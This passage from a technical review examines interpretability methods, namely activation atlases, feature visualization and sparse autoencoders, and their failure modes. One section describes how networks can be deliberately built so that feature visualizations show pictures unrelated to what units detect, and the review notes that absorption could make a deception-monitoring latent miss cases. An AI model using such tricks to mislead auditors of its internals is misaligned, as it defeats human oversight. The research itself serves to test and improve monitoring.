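They then tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs, and in about half when they chose the most effective corner and patch size for each photograph. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that their patches weren't merely covering up evidence for the original class.

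This is good evidence because the atlas led to a surprising prediction about real inputs, and the prediction often came true. It confirms that the network treats certain details of baseballs as evidence for sharks, but it doesn't test the averaging. A list of the photographs whose activations most strongly support "great white shark" might also have contained baseballs, and nobody compared the two methods. A noise patch is also a weak control for the choice of object. Patches of other objects, picked without looking at the atlas, would have shown how much the atlas helped.

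The ten patches are also weak evidence about the other tiles. Carter and colleagues write that many comparisons reveal no such patches, that some tiles have no effect, and that they tested only one model. The test does not involve the arrangement of the map or the paths across it.

### Pathologists read an atlas

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, made atlases of a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of human tissue. They followed the original method closely, but used t-SNE instead of UMAP and, more importantly, minimized ‖h − v‖², the squared distance between the picture's activation h and the mean v. This takes the length of the mean into account, and the distance left at the end shows how closely the picture's activation matches the mean. A large remaining distance would be a sign that the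 optimizer had found no image with that activation.

Four pathologists then labelled the tiles independently. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For nine types of tissue, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on the atlas, and only 0.31 on class visualizations, which are images optimized to maximize the score of one class. Agreement may have been higher on the atlas than on class visualizations because atlas images are optimized to match averages of real activations rather than to push a score to an extreme.

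For cancers, agreement on the atlas was 0.82 with a few broad groups but 0.11 with eleven separate types. Pathologists also agreed less about real images when the categories were finer. Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes from the diseases, not the visualization. But averaging would produce the same result if t-SNE places two similar cancers in the same cells. The means will blend them and the pictures will be hard to tell apart, even if the network separates the individual images well. Comparing agreement on cells that contain a single cancer with agreement on mixed cells would help separate the two explanations.

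The choice of layer further complicates the results. Gustav and colleagues inspected atlases for all 24 layers and chose layer 14, where the classes were well separated but the pictures were not yet too specialized. Although the pathologists agreed on what the pictures show, they are not "faithful reconstructions of internal decision mechanisms", according to Gustav and colleagues. Four experts can all recognize fat cells in a tile even if the network does not use that pattern to identify fat.

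### Pictures that have nothing to do with normal inputs

A more basic question is whether the network processes synthetic pictures as it does photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that it need not. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. If F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts, the new unit in effect computes

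ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so the second term is zero and the unit behaves exactly like F. During feature visualization, E is 0, the first term is zero and the unit behaves like D. Anyone who visualizes it will see a doughnut, although on photographs it responds only to feathers.

The trick is easy because synthetic pictures look so different from photographs that the classifier told them apart 99.5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues used the trick to swap the pictures of a whole layer, and in another version they made the pictures of units show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

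A second method needs no classifier. Feature visualization usually drives a unit far above any value it reaches on photographs, so an extra term that is active only at those values can determine the picture. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

These networks were sabotaged on purpose, so the result matters mainly to people who audit networks built by others. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They visualized the output units of ten randomly chosen classes, ran the pictures back through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures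 scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would do as badly as the synthetic pictures, using two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than the synthetic pictures were to the ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, though synthetic pictures may be a more extreme change than either collection.

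Unnatural colours and textures in a picture of a cat would not be surprising. The mismatch in the middle layers is more damaging, because researchers use feature visualization to argue that those layers detect parts of objects. But the experiment covers only one network and one visualization method, and its pictures are of output units. An atlas tile is made to match the mean activation in a middle layer, so it should score better in that layer, but it could still produce unnatural activations in the earlier ones.

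Geirhos and colleagues also prove that one can infer very little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from its highest and lowest points. For example, suppose two units each take a number between 0 and 1 as input, and both return 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The first stays at 0 until the input passes 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1, while the second rises steadily to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. Feature visualization can produce the same result for both, even though at an input of 0.5 the first returns 0 and the second returns 1.

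For neural networks in general, too, no method of reading the two extreme images is guaranteed to predict even whether a unit's response to a new input will be closer to its highest value or its lowest, without further knowledge of the unit. This is a worst-case result, so particular pictures can still be informative, but nobody can tell which ones from the pictures alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

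### Synthetic pictures against photographs

Supporters of feature visualization have argued that it isolates what causes a unit to respond. Photographs do this less easily, since a photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the dog. If this is right, people who see synthetic pictures should be better than people who see photographs at predicting how the unit's response changes when part of an image is removed.

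Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the prediction with units from nine layers of InceptionV1. For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. They were recruited online, in five groups of 50. Most could consult nine reference images for the unit, and the kind of image depended on their group.

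| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67% (± 4) |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for one patch, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures | 66 to 67% |
| None | 60% (± 3) |

Synthetic pictures helped, but no more than photographs did, and the improvement over no references was modest. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

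The task is narrow. The squares were all the same size, and may often have been too large or too small to separate an eye from a face. Some units were also much easier to predict than others, and the study tested single units, whereas an atlas shows average activations. But the study still undermines the main reason for preferring a synthetic picture to a set of photographs. An atlas could show a few real patches from each cell with almost no extra work, and a reader would then see at once if half of them were fur and half were water.

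### Does a more realistic picture tell the truth?

Newer methods are designed to make the pictures look more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing a unit's response. To picture a class, it starts with 50 photographs of that class. A channel is one number of the activation, measured at every position in the image. For each channel, the method sorts the values within each photograph and averages the 50 sorted lists. It then adjusts the picture until its sorted values match the average, in several layers at once. This discourages the repeated eyes or feathers seen in older methods, because few photographs strongly activate a channel at so many positions.

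The target is again an average, so it may match none of the photographs. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by first clustering the photographs of a class, then making one picture for each cluster.

The VITAL paper judged the pictures for ResNet50 by how often ResNet50 itself assigned them to the right class and how often CLIP did. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text, so its accuracy gives some idea of how recognizable the pictures are. The paper compared VITAL with three earlier methods. The Fourier method is standard feature visualization, which builds the image from waves. MACO is similar but fixes the strengths of the waves to those of a typical photograph and optimizes only their positions. DeepInversion, like VITAL, uses statistics of real activations.

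| Images | ResNet50 correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | n/a | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| VITAL with 20 photographs from outside the class added | 99.9% | 47.3% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |

VITAL's pictures are almost as recognizable as photographs, which is a large improvement. But the third row suggests that much of the improvement comes from the reference photographs. Adding unrelated photographs to the reference set made the pictures far less recognizable to CLIP, while ResNet50 still classified them almost perfectly. The network can thus classify very different pictures equally well, and the reference photographs strongly influence which of them the reader sees.

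People also preferred VITAL. In a study with 42 participants that followed the design of Zimmermann and colleagues, people answered correctly 95% of the time for units inside the network with its pictures, compared with 89% for MACO and 87% for the Fourier method. However, Görgün and colleagues report no groups that saw real photographs or no pictures, the comparisons that made synthetic pictures look unnecessary in 2021. In another study, 58 people rated how well pictures of inner units matched photographs that excite those units. This favours a method that builds its pictures from the statistics of such photographs.

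VITAL's pictures should also do better on the similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues, though partly because VITAL aims to reproduce natural activations layer by layer, which is what the test looks for. Geirhos and colleagues also describe how a realistic picture could pass the test and still mislead. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would produce natural activations throughout the network, but viewers would conclude that the unit detects cows.

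Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Their unweighted picture of agaric, a kind of mushroom, shows a whole mushroom, while the weighted one shows little except the cap and its colouring, which seem to be what the network relies on. They describe this as a trade-off between being easy for people to interpret and being faithful to the model's reasoning, so the less complete picture is probably the more faithful one here.

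A generative model, such as the diffusion models behind modern image generators, would make the pictures even more realistic. Görgün and colleagues are wary of this because a viewer couldn't tell which details came from the network and which from the generator. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to every method that borrows from real photographs. Testing the network on photographs of an empty meadow and of a cow on a beach would show whether the unit that seems to detect cows responds to the cow or to the meadow, which a more realistic picture would not.

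## How a learned dictionary can merge, split or invent features

A centroid or an atlas tile averages whole activations, so it blends everything they contain. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks each activation into parts, which researchers hope are the network's own features. But it is trained only to reconstruct each activation accurately from a few parts, and the dictionary of parts that does this best can differ from the network's own features.

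### What training rewards

The encoder, which computes the latents, and the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them, start with random weights. For each batch of activations from one layer, training compares every activation x with its rebuilt version x̂ and computes the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS

where S is a penalty for codes that aren't sparse and λ sets its weight. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches, often over hundreds of millions of tokens.

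*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives this loss with an optional extra term that revives latents that never become active. In the standard version, S is the L1 norm, the sum of the codes' absolute values. TopK autoencoders have no penalty, because the encoder's last step keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the b × K largest values across a batch of b activations, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU keeps a latent's value only if it exceeds a threshold, and a penalty controls how many do.

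The dictionary's training loss does not depend on later layers. If two networks produced identical activations at one layer, but their later layers used them in completely different ways, the same training run would produce the same dictionary for both.

### One latent for red squares

Suppose a network sees pictures of single objects, each with one of 10 colours and one of 10 shapes. Each colour and each shape has its own vector of length 1, all 20 vectors are perpendicular, and each activation is the sum of one colour vector and one shape vector. A dictionary with 20 atoms, one for each colour and each shape, reconstructs every activation exactly using two active latents. A dictionary with 100 atoms, one for each colour-shape pair such as "red square" or "blue circle", does the same using only one.

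The combined dictionary is therefore sparser and has a lower L1 penalty. The separate atoms are each active at strength 1, for a total of 2. The "red square" atom, which has length 1 and points halfway between the two arrows, is active at strength √2, or about 1.41. In a TopK autoencoder with K = 1, separate atoms would leave half of each activation's squared length unexplained. With K = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct these activations exactly, but real activations contain much more than a colour and a shape, and the combined dictionary leaves one latent free to reconstruct something else.

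The loss doesn't penalise the 80 extra atoms, because the researcher fixes the size of the dictionary in advance. Even a small dictionary wouldn't always prevent the problem, because with two colours and two shapes, both solutions have four atoms.

Whether the combined "red square" atom is a mistake depends on how later layers use the activations. If one later unit responds to anything red and another to anything square, the network uses two features and the dictionary has merged them. With the same activations, a later unit could instead compute ReLU(red + square − 1), where "red" and "square" are 1 if present and 0 otherwise. That unit responds only to red squares, so the combined atom is close to what the network uses.

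Sparsity can favour separate atoms over combined ones. If a picture contains three colours and three shapes, separate atoms need six active latents, while combined atoms need nine, one for each pairing. (Three pairings that don't overlap would also add up to the right activation, but the encoder scores each latent separately and gives all nine the same score, so it can't pick out three.) With k colours and k shapes, separate atoms need 2k latents and combined atoms need k², so the counts are equal at k = 2 and separate atoms use fewer latents from k = 3. A well-tuned autoencoder should then find the separate atoms, whether or not the network uses them separately.

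Some evidence of merging comes from training a second sparse autoencoder on the atoms of the first. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment, which broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites similar results from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) as evidence that many latents are mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones. But the second autoencoder is also trained to be sparse, so the parts it finds aren't necessarily the network's features either.

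### Absorption: the word that does not start with S

A general feature and a specific one can be harder to separate than colours and shapes. Whenever a language model reads the word "short", its activation contains both the features "starts with S" and "short". Suppose the activation is (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for other words that start with S. With one latent for each feature, "short" needs two active latents with a total strength of 2.

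In a sparser solution, the second latent's atom can point along (1, 1), so that this latent rebuilds "short" by itself at strength 1.41. The first latent must then be inactive for "short". Its encoder can do this by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the latent that seems to mean "starts with S" now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another.

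They first reproduced it with four known features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was present in 25% of the activations and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent switched off whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's atom became a mixture of both features. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features perfectly.

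The researchers looked for absorption in a language model using Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict those letters from its activations. In layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of S words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

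The atom of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" latent 1085 was about five times as strong as the main latent usually is, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually does. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's choice of letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of its atom that lay along the probe's direction. The model therefore used "starts with S" for this word, even though the main latent was inactive.

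This is hard to spot by reading examples, because people usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most, and those don't include the texts it misses. The researchers instead measured an absorption rate, which is the share of words correctly classified by the probe for which all the main letter latents are inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate rose with wider dictionaries and lower L0. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is only weakened or several latents take its place. It also can't be used after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

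First letters are a convenient test for absorption because the right answer is known for every word. Someone who uses a latent to monitor a model for deception doesn't have known answers to check it against, and absorption would make the latent miss cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

### Hedging: too few latents

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, but the experiments in *Feature Hedging* show that small dictionaries mix features together. If a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, its reconstruction error is often lowest when one latent represents a mixture of them.

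Suppose that 30% of activations contain only a parent feature, 10% contain both the parent and its child, and the rest contain neither. The two features are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the autoencoder has a single latent that uses the same direction to read and rebuild activations. If its atom is exactly the parent, it misses the child in the 10% of activations that contain it, for a mean squared error of 0.10. Adding 0.30 of the child's vector to the atom lowers the error to 0.07. The latent now makes a small error when only the parent is present, but a smaller error than before when both are present, and squared error gives more weight to large mistakes.

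Chanin and colleagues calculated loss curves for these same frequencies and also found that the loss was lowest when the latent mixed the two features. Adding a penalty on the size of the code didn't change where the minimum fell. In other experiments, the amount of the second feature in the latent depended on how the two features were correlated. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent included a negative amount of it. When the two were independent, the latent matched the first feature correctly, but the decoder's bias included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, exactly its frequency.

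Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers measured hedging, in which a latent absorbs part of a feature missing from the dictionary, by adding latents. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent for the missing feature should take over that part, and the old latent's atom should change along the new atom's direction. The hedging degree is the average size of the old atoms' changes along the new atoms' directions, minus the average size of their changes along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was highest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at the largest size, 65,536 latents.

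In one example, a new latent responded to the web code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. The theory predicts pairs like this. The average is less conclusive because random directions are a weak comparison. New atoms tend to point where activations vary most, and old atoms may drift in those directions for reasons unrelated to hedging.

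*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed a remedy for absorption. A matryoshka autoencoder is a set of nested dictionaries, each of which has to rebuild the activation alone. The smallest might use the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and so on. The smallest dictionary has no specific latent that could represent "short" in place of a general one. But the narrowness that prevents this absorption also makes hedging worse.

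Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption and hedging by giving smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the two can cancel at the right weight. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, weighting each dictionary 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several measures, including how well small groups of latents identified known concepts. They also showed that one weight can't always balance every feature, because some children are more common than others.

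### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the number of active latents, has a correct value. Researchers often treat it as a matter of taste, since more active latents give a better reconstruction and fewer are easier to read. The red squares are a simple example, because every picture contains two features and an autoencoder limited to one active latent gets a lower error by merging them.

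Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at a time. Some pairs of features occurred together more often than chance and others less often. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 (the average number of latents active per input) of 11 found every feature. With an L0 of 18 some of its latents were mixtures of features, and with an L0 of 5 all of them were.

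At an L0 of 5, the mixtures lowered the trained dictionary's mean squared error to 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same number of latents. Anyone who chose between the two by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one. Better training wouldn't help, because when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can lower the error, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove. In a smaller test with five features, an average of two present per input, they started training from the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved the dictionary away from the correct one.

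One proposed way to choose L0 for a language model is to measure how much the atoms overlap. Atoms that mix the same features point in similar directions, which raises the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents also identified known concepts best when L0 was near 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

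The figure of 200 is a rough guide. In one layer of Gemma, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so one L0 may not suit every latent. The letter experiments found the cleanest first-letter latents at much lower L0s, around 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though Chanin and colleagues warned against treating these as optimal. The idea of a correct L0 also rests on the assumption that activations are sums of separate features, each with its own direction.

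### Splitting categories and curves

As a dictionary grows, its latents often become more specific. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent, which may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If later layers treat all punctuation alike, the dictionary no longer contains the feature they use. The letter experiments found a milder case, in which one latent responded to words beginning with a capital L and another to words beginning with a small l. This does little harm because both latents are easy to find and combine.

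A dictionary can also cut up a continuous feature, as k-means does with the ring of compass directions. If the ring has radius 1, atoms for north, east, south and west can rebuild any direction exactly, but most directions need two of them. If only one latent can be active, the best solution spaces n atoms evenly around the ring, and the share of the squared length that remains unexplained is

½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

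This is 18% with 4 atoms, 2.3% with 12 and 0.03% with 100. Each of the 12 atoms will be as easy to name as a cluster of years, and someone reading the dictionary will count 12 features where there is one.

Extra atoms for the ring can also take the place of atoms for other features. If every activation contains a direction on the ring, going from 12 atoms to 24 lowers the mean squared error by 0.017, or 0.0014 per extra atom. An atom for a separate feature of the same length that occurs in one activation in a thousand can lower the error by at most 0.001. Training can therefore reduce the error more by adding atoms to the ring than by learning the rare feature.

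Real models contain such curves. Sparse autoencoders trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer find a set of latents that each cover part of the range of token positions in the text. The days of the week are naturally separate points, but a latent for each day would still leave out the circle they form. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use this circle for calendar arithmetic.

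### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some critics conclude from cases like these that decomposing one layer in isolation finds features of the activations, which describe that layer's activations as briefly as possible. They see no reason to expect these to match features of the model, which make the causal graph of the network's whole computation as simple as possible.

A learned dictionary can invent features partly because activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose a network takes two numbers as input, and in all the data these numbers lie on a complicated curve. The network may treat the numbers as unrelated, but its activations will still lie on some version of the curve, and a large dictionary will describe it piece by piece. Even if the network does use the curve, it may divide it differently from the dictionary. The dictionary might split the curve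 into 500 small segments while the network uses 100 directions, which distinguish points coarsely along most of the curve and very finely where the differences matter.

A learned dictionary can also find features that are by-products of how a network calculates something. Suppose a network has to compute a number's absolute value. One neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. The activation is (3, 0) for 3 and (0, 3) for −3, and the sum is 3 in both cases. A sparse autoencoder with one active latent per input finds two latents that correspond perfectly to positive and negative numbers, even though the next layer's result doesn't depend on the sign.

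This example is easy to interpret correctly because the next layer uses only one direction. The critics also consider a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions at once, with ten neurons for each. Each function would produce activity in ten dimensions, of which later layers might use only one, and the dimensions of different functions would overlap. A dictionary could then contain many latents that seem to relate to a real task but whose connections to the next layer make little sense.

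The first reply is that a dictionary can be useful without matching the network's own units. Any description of the network in words such as "red" and "square" is a translation, and a latent for red squares correctly indicates that the picture contains something red and something square. Little is lost for causal questions either. If colour and shape affect the output independently, the difference that colour makes is the average effect of the ten red latents minus the average effect of the ten blue ones. Knowing which concepts are present would be a great improvement on having only thousands of raw numbers, even without knowing how the network divides those concepts up. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for a related purpose, discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for.

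The second reply is that researchers can use interventions to filter out structure that belongs only to the data. If changing an activation along the curve doesn't affect the output, they can discard the latents that represent the curve. They can also build this test into training by rewarding dictionaries whose rebuilt activations preserve the network's output or whose latents have sparse effects on it. A single layer is still a sensible place to start, even if it may be an incomplete source of information, because in many architectures it contains everything the rest of the network needs to make its prediction.

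The critics answer that the first reply would also justify using the raw neuron values, which contain all the network's features, divided up differently, and represent the activations with no error. If the raw values aren't good enough, a dictionary has to be judged by whether its units are the right ones. The critics see the second reply as a concession, because someone who needs the later layers to decide which latents are real is no longer decomposing one layer in isolation. They also doubt that existing methods of this kind solve every case. For example, a transcoder is a dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input. If the layer merely rotates the curve from the earlier example, the transcoder can still describe it piece by piece.

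An effect on the output also doesn't show that a latent is one of the network's units. Setting "positive number" to zero changes the output from 3 to 0, so the latent passes the usual test. The problem appears only when "positive number" is replaced with "negative number" at the same strength and the output stays at 3. A direction close to the network's own will also pass many tests, and there is often no independent standard for what a correct intervention should do.

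The critics acknowledge that their examples don't prove the approach hopeless, and they don't claim that dictionaries contain only combined features. Their argument is strongest against claims about mechanism, such as a diagram in which "red square" causes some later latent. The first reply is strong when the purpose is exploration, but it works less well for absorption than for merging, because a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire misleads people about what the activation contains.

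### Where the laboratories stand

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete decomposition as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety, with progress measured by experiment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities substantially, from mainly trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components to concentrating on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

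Neither team presents this as a final judgment on dictionaries. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a new variety. But some of the company's recent work considers what later layers do, as the critics recommend. The May *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

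Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from an activation without learning a dictionary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions, so it has some of the problems of other averages. According to the *Circuits Updates* for October, some positions have gradients noisy enough to corrupt the mean. An improved version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts.

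Other researchers have returned to studying neurons, which dictionaries were supposed to replace. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that earlier researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job when their activity is positive and one when it is negative. If that holds up, the case for learning a separate dictionary is much weaker than it seemed, and researchers could avoid the merging and splitting that learning one introduces.

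In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

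A neuron is part of the network, so a dictionary's training objective can't have invented it, but its description still summarizes many inputs. Comparison with random text is an easy test because most of that text is unrelated to what a given neuron detects, so a description could pass while missing exceptions like "short". Cammarata also notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing.

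## Dictionary directions far from the data, and dictionaries that change between runs

Researchers don't know a real network's true features, so they can't check a learned dictionary against them and look for warning signs instead. One is an atom that points away from every real activation. Another is an atom that disappears when they retrain the dictionary from a different random start.

### Measuring the distance to real activations

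In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues define an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. For k atoms dᵢ and a set of activations aⱼ, all scaled to length 1,

OOD score = 1 − (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (dᵢ · aⱼ)

This score takes each atom's highest cosine similarity to any real activation, averages these values over all atoms, and subtracts the average from 1. A score of 0 means every atom points in the same direction as some real activation.

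A correct dictionary can have a high score. When every review in the restaurant-review network mentions exactly two topics, each activation is 60 degrees from both topics' arrows, so the dictionary with atoms for food, price and service scores 0.5. A dictionary with one atom for each pair of topics scores 0, even though the last layer uses the topics separately.

The score also doesn't depend on length. The two centroids that k-means finds for the ring of compass directions lie well inside the ring, but they score 0 because each points in the same direction as a real activation.

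### Matching the atoms of two runs

Two runs can learn the same atoms in a different order, so researchers have to match them before comparing the dictionaries. They compute the cosine similarity of every atom in one dictionary with every atom in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Fel and colleagues call the average similarity of the pairs the stability of the dictionary. A stability of 1 means both runs found the same atoms. A simpler method matches each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several atoms share that neighbour.

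Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found little difference between the two methods. They trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its atom each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other run.

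Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

An average stability of 0.5 could mean that half of the atoms reappeared in another run and the rest are new, or that every atom reappeared but tilted by 60 degrees. In the Pythia dictionaries, the similarities fell into a high group and a low group, which is closer to the first case.

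Latents without a counterpart in the other run can still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The closest latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A good description is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latent.

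### Atoms made from cluster centres

Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal sparse autoencoder to keep atoms close to the data and make them more stable. An ordinary autoencoder can point its atoms anywhere. The archetypal version builds them from real activations:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is an atom. C holds 32,000 centroids, which k-means finds before training. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of centroids. Λ lets each atom differ from its average by at most a fixed distance δ. Training adjusts W and Λ but not C. The version with Λ is called relaxed.

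They compared dictionaries of 2,000 atoms for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The comparison included convex NMF, an older method that also builds its atoms from weighted averages of activations.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |

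The relaxed archetypal autoencoder seemed to combine the stability of the older method with the accuracy of the newer one.

Fel and colleagues also ran two tests with known answers. The plausibility test takes the direction along which a classifier's last layer scores each class, finds the closest atom, and averages the cosine similarities across classes. With about 32,000 atoms, the relaxed version with δ = 1 scored 0.56 on the image classifier ConvNeXt, compared with 0.17 for TopK. On a vision transformer, the scores were 0.50 and 0.29. This is better evidence than closeness to the data, because the network does use these directions. But a dictionary built from centroids may have an advantage, because the direction for a class probably points towards where its images cluster in the last layer.

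The identifiability test uses collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. The dictionary has one atom per object. For each object, the test finds the latent and threshold that best predict whether the object is in the collage. On DINOv2, these predictions were right 81% of the time with the TopK autoencoder and 94% with the relaxed archetypal version. Most objects are absent from any one collage, so if all are equally common, a latent that never fired would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The TopK autoencoder had therefore learned little about the objects, and the archetypal version's improvement is larger than it looks.

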